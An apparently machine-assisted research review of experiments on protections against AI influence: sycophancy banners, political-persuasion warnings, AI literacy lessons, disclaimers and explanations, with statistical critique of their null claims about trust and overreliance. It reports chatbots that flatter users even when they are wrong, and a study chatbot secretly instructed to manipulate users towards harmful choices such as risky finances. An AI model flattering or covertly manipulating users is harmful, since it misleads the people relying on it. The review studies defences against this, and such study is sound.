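The two sets of results look more alike in the same units. The intervals imply an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations in the housing experiment and about 0.14 in the second experiment. These figures use the variation left after adjusting for earlier attitudes, so they would be smaller on the unadjusted scale that Ibrahim and colleagues used. A warning that became known for halving persuasion would therefore have been right at their margin for a meaningful effect, and could easily have counted as having none.

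Chance could account for much of the remaining difference in the feeling of being in the right. The two explicit banners reduced that feeling by a combined 0.08, and the gap between that and 0.15 is well within chance (p = 0.33). For repair, the combined benefit was 0.02, and chance is a less plausible explanation (p = 0.05). As a share of the harm, the explicit banners removed about 13% of the effect on feeling in the right, with an upper bound of 28%. That is compatible with the political warning's 9% to 40% from the analysis in points, but not with the 37% to 60% from the analysis in percentages. Whether the results conflict therefore depends partly on which of those analyses is right.

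If the difference is real, it may come from the direction in which the chatbot pushes people. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against what participants already believed. A warning gave participants a reason to distrust it and keep their original view, which counted as protection. A sycophantic chatbot supports what users already believe, so users who distrust it and keep their original view may still think they were in the right. A warning that the chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong" also helps only people who suspect they are wrong.

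Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several explanations. Flattery may work through feelings of being understood and cared for, which the banners did not significantly change. People may also accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. They cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment varied only the banner, so it did not test any of them.

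Wording may matter too. The political warning explained that someone could instruct a chatbot to manipulate its users. The disclosure of purpose that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, which cut persuasion by 6.8 points, made the same point about a particular chatbot. The sycophancy banners described a tendency to agree but did not mention anyone with a motive. It is less clear whether more detail helps. Adding the chatbot's aim to the political warning increased its effect by only 0.27 points, but the interval extends roughly 3 points either side, about the size of the general warning's whole effect.

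The warnings also appeared in different places. Participants in the political experiments read a paragraph before they started, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept people on their card for at least ten seconds. The sycophancy banner sat above a conversation about a personal conflict, where people had good reason to look at the messages instead. If only half of the participants read the banner and it had no effect on the rest, an average benefit of 0.08 across all participants would mean a benefit of about 0.16 for those who read it.

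Finally, a short conversation can change some of these outcomes more easily than others. Few people have a settled view on zoning reform, but people who describe a quarrel with a friend have usually already decided who was to blame. The political experiments also adjusted for attitudes measured before the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues measured whether people felt they were in the right and were willing to repair the relationship only afterwards, which made a modest benefit harder to detect or rule out.

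## Claims about trust and reliance

Researchers who study protections against AI mistakes use the word "trust" for several different measures. Stated trust is a rating, such as a seven-point score for how reliable a chatbot seems. Reliance is how often people follow the chatbot's advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) calls rejecting correct advice underreliance, the opposite of overreliance.

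Stated trust can change without a matching change in reliance. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave people image-classification advice that became less accurate for a while and then recovered. Stated trust fell and stayed lower, but people performed as well with the later advice as they had before the errors.

Total reliance is also a poor guide to appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI advises on 100 decisions and is right about 50 of them.

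| Effect of the intervention | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Better judgement | 42 | 18 | 60 | 74 |
| Worse judgement | 28 | 32 | 60 | 46 |
| General suspicion | 28 | 18 | 46 | 60 |

A study that counted only how often people followed the AI could not show whether their judgement had improved or worsened. General suspicion cuts overreliance from 50% to 36%, but the number of appropriate decisions does not rise. With a more accurate AI, the same suspicion would make decisions worse. If the AI were right 90 times out of 100, the same drop of 14 percentage points would lead people to reject about 13 more pieces of correct advice and only one more piece of wrong advice.

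A claim about overreliance needs two margins, one for how much less often people follow wrong advice and one for how much less often they follow correct advice. It also needs a clear definition of overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone first answers correctly and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. Many studies never ask for a first answer, so they also count people who would have been wrong anyway.

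### A short lesson for 36 students

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people how AI systems work and where they fail. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a brief version of such teaching on Estonian students in their last year of school. One group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other group read only a general introduction. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of those answers were wrong.

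Among the 36 students analyzed, the 19 who had the lesson adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the 17 who did not. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The largest reduction in the 90% interval is 24 points.

This study can therefore rule out only reductions of more than 24 points, or 43% of the control group's overreliance. The data do not rule out that a five-minute text saved each student from almost one of the four wrong answers, which would be a remarkable success. Puppart and Aru acknowledge that the sample is small, but they suggest that any effect is probably not large. Their interval extends to a d of about 0.83, which is large by the usual convention. If the lesson did nothing, a study would need about 105 students per group for an 80%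 chance of ruling out a 10-point reduction.

The evidence of harm is stronger. Students who had the lesson rejected 36.8% of ChatGPT's correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a difference of 17.7 points (95% interval 2 to 33). The general suspicion row of the table fits the data quite well. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because general suspicion should have reduced overreliance too, but overreliance did fall in their sample, and the interval for that effect includes a fall of 17.7 points. If the two measures were uncorrelated, the difference between the two effects would have a p-value of about 0.4.

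Some features of the design make the results harder to interpret. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer chose from four options that did not include it, so anyone who rejected a correct answer was certain to be wrong. Those who rejected a wrong answer found the right one only 22 times out of 69, little better than guessing, so even a lesson that ended overreliance would have helped few students solve the puzzles. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students for reading the intervention text in under 30 seconds. If all five were in the lesson group, as the paper's wording suggests, the comparison is no longer fully random.

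The title's unqualified "does not reduce" is therefore unsupported, and other studies suggest the opposite. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

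### An instruction to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau tried telling people to be careful with AI advice. Across four experiments, 131 people classified 216 images, first alone and then in a second session with advice they believed came from an AI. They either sorted geometric shapes by hidden rules or distinguished photographs from AI-generated pictures. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except in a middle phase when its accuracy dropped in steps to 45%. Before the second session, some people read that they should use the AI but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The others read that it performed well, might make some errors, and was worth using.

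The main outcome was sensitivity (d′), which is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two kinds of image apart. It is different from the standardised effect d. The advice improved sensitivity by 0.85 among people told to be sceptical (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) and by 0.89 among the others (0.82 to 0.95). According to the abstract, the instruction "does not improve but rather worsens" performance. A difference of 0.04 between these estimates does not establish that the instruction worsened performance. The wording in the discussion section is more cautious, describing no change with a small negative tendency.

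The intervals also look too narrow for a claim about people in general. They extend about 0.07 either side of the estimate, while the intervals for average sensitivity in each phase extend 0.2 or more. The narrower intervals probably reflect how precisely the researchers measured these 131 people and leave out how much another sample might differ. If scores in the two sessions correlated at 0.7, the 90% interval for the instruction's effect would run from about −0.23 to 0.15. That still rules out a benefit of more than about a sixth of the improvement from the advice, so this null result is far more informative than the one for the lesson.

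People told to be sceptical followed 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% for the others. Peters and Scharlau report a Bayes factor of about 12 in favour of no difference, but they calculated it as if the 5,742 decisions by 131 people were independent. If people's rates of following wrong advice varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 90% interval for the difference would run from a 7.5-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

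The clearest sign of harm is that correct advice improved sensitivity by 0.13 less among people told to be sceptical. The interval for this difference excludes zero, though it is probably also too narrow. The results varied between the experiments, and only one of the four showed the expected benefit.

The instruction may have been too weak to test whether scepticism helps. It raised stated distrust by only 0.16 on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.14 to 0.46). Across both groups, people who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from correct advice. General suspicion would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not assign people's level of distrust, so other differences between people could explain it.

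### Disclaimers and 378 ratings

A disclaimer that stays on the screen might work better than an instruction people read once. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which such a disclaimer reduced overreliance. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), however, concludes that disclaimers did little to reduce trust, and suggests that they can even increase it by making a system seem honest about its limits. Its evidence is 378 ratings of short texts on finance, medicine and AI, which had either no disclaimer or one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top.

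The 378 ratings came from 52 people, about seven each. If ratings by the same person correlated at 0.3, the average trust rating would be only as precise as an average from about 130 people rating one text each. Comparisons between disclaimers lose less precision, because each person saw several versions and Todkar's statistical model allows for some people being more trusting in general. But that model assumes that a disclaimer affects everyone equally, and the paper's own explanation is that some people take it as a warning and others as a sign of honesty.

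The design could have shown whether disclaimers reduce trust, since 99 of the ratings were for texts without one. If the true difference were zero, a simple comparison would give a 90% interval of about ±0.17 points on the five-point scale, or ±0.2 standard deviations. The paper does not report this comparison. It relies instead on the high average trust of 3.94 out of 5 across all the texts, including those without a disclaimer. High trust also does not indicate overreliance unless the texts were wrong, and Todkar describes them as neutral, general guidance.

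The paper reports how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. Those who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, and the averages for the three kinds of disclaimer ranged from 3.23 to 3.40. Because people credited even a missing disclaimer with moderate influence, these ratings can't measure the effect of a real one. The paper also suggests that people overlook banners, based partly on the banner's influence rating of 3.11 on AI texts, just below the 3.12 for no disclaimer. With so few ratings, chance would typically produce a gap more than 20 times as large.

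Todkar describes the study as exploratory, and it yields a hypothesis worth testing. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. A few such comments do not show that disclaimers increase trust on average.

### Exposing a manipulative chatbot

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a much more forceful intervention. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial choices. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the manipulative replies, and they could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive behind it.

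| Outcome | Without disclosures | With disclosures | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is ethical (1 to 7) | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| Chatbot has good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| Chatbot is reliable (1 to 7) | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| Chatbot is capable (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| Intention to act on the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 | −0.50 |

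The ratings are the least surprising result, because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them are unlikely to call it ethical. The belief shift is better evidence of protection. After adjustment for topic, the disclosures reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3), or between about half and all of the shift in the other group. Unlike the banners about sycophancy, the disclosures clearly reduced both trust in the chatbot and its influence.

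It is less certain whether behaviour changed. Participants' intention to act on the advice fell by one point, but nobody had to act on it, so the study did not measure reliance directly. Smith and colleagues also classified 1,927 messages that people wrote to the chatbot and found no resistance in about 40% of them. They classified only messages from conversations with disclosures, so the results cannot show whether the disclosures made people push back more.

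The study also cannot show whether the disclosures improved appropriate reliance, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. A participant who rejected everything it said would have looked perfectly protected. To test for general suspicion, the study would need another arm in which people talk to an honest chatbot and sometimes see a mistaken tag.

Mistaken tags are likely in practice. The tags in the experiment came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real product usually could not access. When the researchers tried an AI classifier that used only the conversation, its tags matched those of human annotators barely more often than chance. The large effects therefore come from a nearly ideal version of the tool.

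### Whether explanations reduce overreliance

Another common proposal is to have an AI explain its advice so that people can catch its mistakes. Doubts about this go back to experiments such as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

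Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found exceptions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. On this account, people have little reason to read an explanation that takes as much effort to check as the problem takes to solve. When participants solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided.

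Later papers often leave out this condition. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) states in its review of earlier work that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a finding that explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources had a more balanced effect.

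Recent experiments have had mixed results, and few measure the same thing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation changed how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03) but had no significant effect on their accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that adding explanations to the AI's answers made people more confident but not more accurate. Underreliance may have been the larger problem in that study, since people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answers of an AI described as about 76% accurate.

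*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of an appropriate decision by 16% (95% interval 0% to 33%). It also reports that explanations did not measurably reduce people's willingness to overrule wrong advice, which is another null claim that needs a margin. It did not find that explanations affected people's use of right and wrong advice differently, so part of the gain could have come from people following the AI more often in general, which improves decisions if the AI is usually right.

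How an AI presents explanations seems to affect how much people rely on it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance, perhaps because people had to work out the rest themselves. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an approach that adapted the AI's behaviour to the user's trust. When trust was low, people saw supporting explanations, which were meant to reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance.

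The largest recent synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI stands for explainable AI), compares AI advice with and without explanations using 68 estimates from 7,706 people. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15).

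These results are good evidence that the average benefit is below 0.2 standard deviations, but they do not show that explanations never help. I² was 50%, which together with the precision of the average implies a between-study spread of about 0.2. A 95% prediction interval would run from roughly −0.3 to 0.5, so explanations could do noticeable harm in one setting and a lot of good in another. I² fell to 15% when Haag removed the five most unusual estimates, but removing the results that disagree most always makes the rest look more consistent. The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies.

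Haag also uses accuracy as the outcome, and accuracy can improve while overreliance gets worse. Suppose an AI advises people on a choice between two options and is right 80% of the time. If explanations lead people to follow 88% of its correct advice instead of 80%, and 60% of its wrong advice instead of 50%, accuracy rises by 4.4 percentage points even though overreliance rises by 10 points. We therefore cannot infer how explanations affect overreliance from a near-zero average effect on accuracy.

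The evidence supports the claim that explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance. The word "reliably" is necessary because explanations do reduce overreliance for at least some tasks and designs.

### Claims that a warning has no side effect on trust

A protection looks better if it leaves people's trust in AI intact, and researchers often cite a non-significant result as evidence that it does. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand report that a warning made chatbots less persuasive and did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points more among warned people on a 0 to 100 scale (95% interval from 2.35 points more to 0.69 points less). They take the non-significant result as a sign that the warning protects specifically against political persuasion.

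They state no margin for trust. The 90% interval extends to a fall in trust of about 2.1 points, so the conclusion depends on how large a fall would matter.

| Largest acceptable fall in trust | p-value against a fall that large | Excluded at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.41 | No |
| 2 points | 0.07 | No |
| 3 points | 0.003 | Yes |
| 5 points | below 0.001 | Yes |

The data cannot exclude a fall in trust about as large as the warning's pooled effect on persuasion, which was only 2.06 points. That effect is smaller than the margin of 3 points out of 100 that many readers would accept as a negligible loss of trust. If the estimated effects on trust and persuasion were uncorrelated, the difference between them would have a p-value of about 0.23. The trust result is therefore weak support for calling the warning's effect specific. It does not show that the warning was indiscriminate,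 because a point of trust may matter less than a point of attitude.

Correcting for several tests can also make a side effect easier to dismiss. Smith and colleagues asked people four questions about AI assistants in general, before the study and again after revealing the manipulation. Belief that assistants give useful and competent advice fell by 0.17 standard deviations more in the group with disclosures. The reported p-value of 0.25 has been multiplied by four to correct for the four tests, and the 90% interval for the additional fall is from about 0.02 to 0.32 standard deviations.

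A warning about chatbots would do harm if it led people to reject accurate advice, as the Estonian students did after their lesson. Lower stated trust may not be a problem, because someone who has just learned that a chatbot can present one side of an issue perhaps ought to trust it a little less. Researchers could test whether a warning makes people reject accurate advice by giving correct advice to warned and unwarned people and setting a margin for how much less often the warned group may follow it. If 80% of unwarned people would follow a single piece of correct advice and the warning made no difference, a study with about 790 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 5 percentage points.
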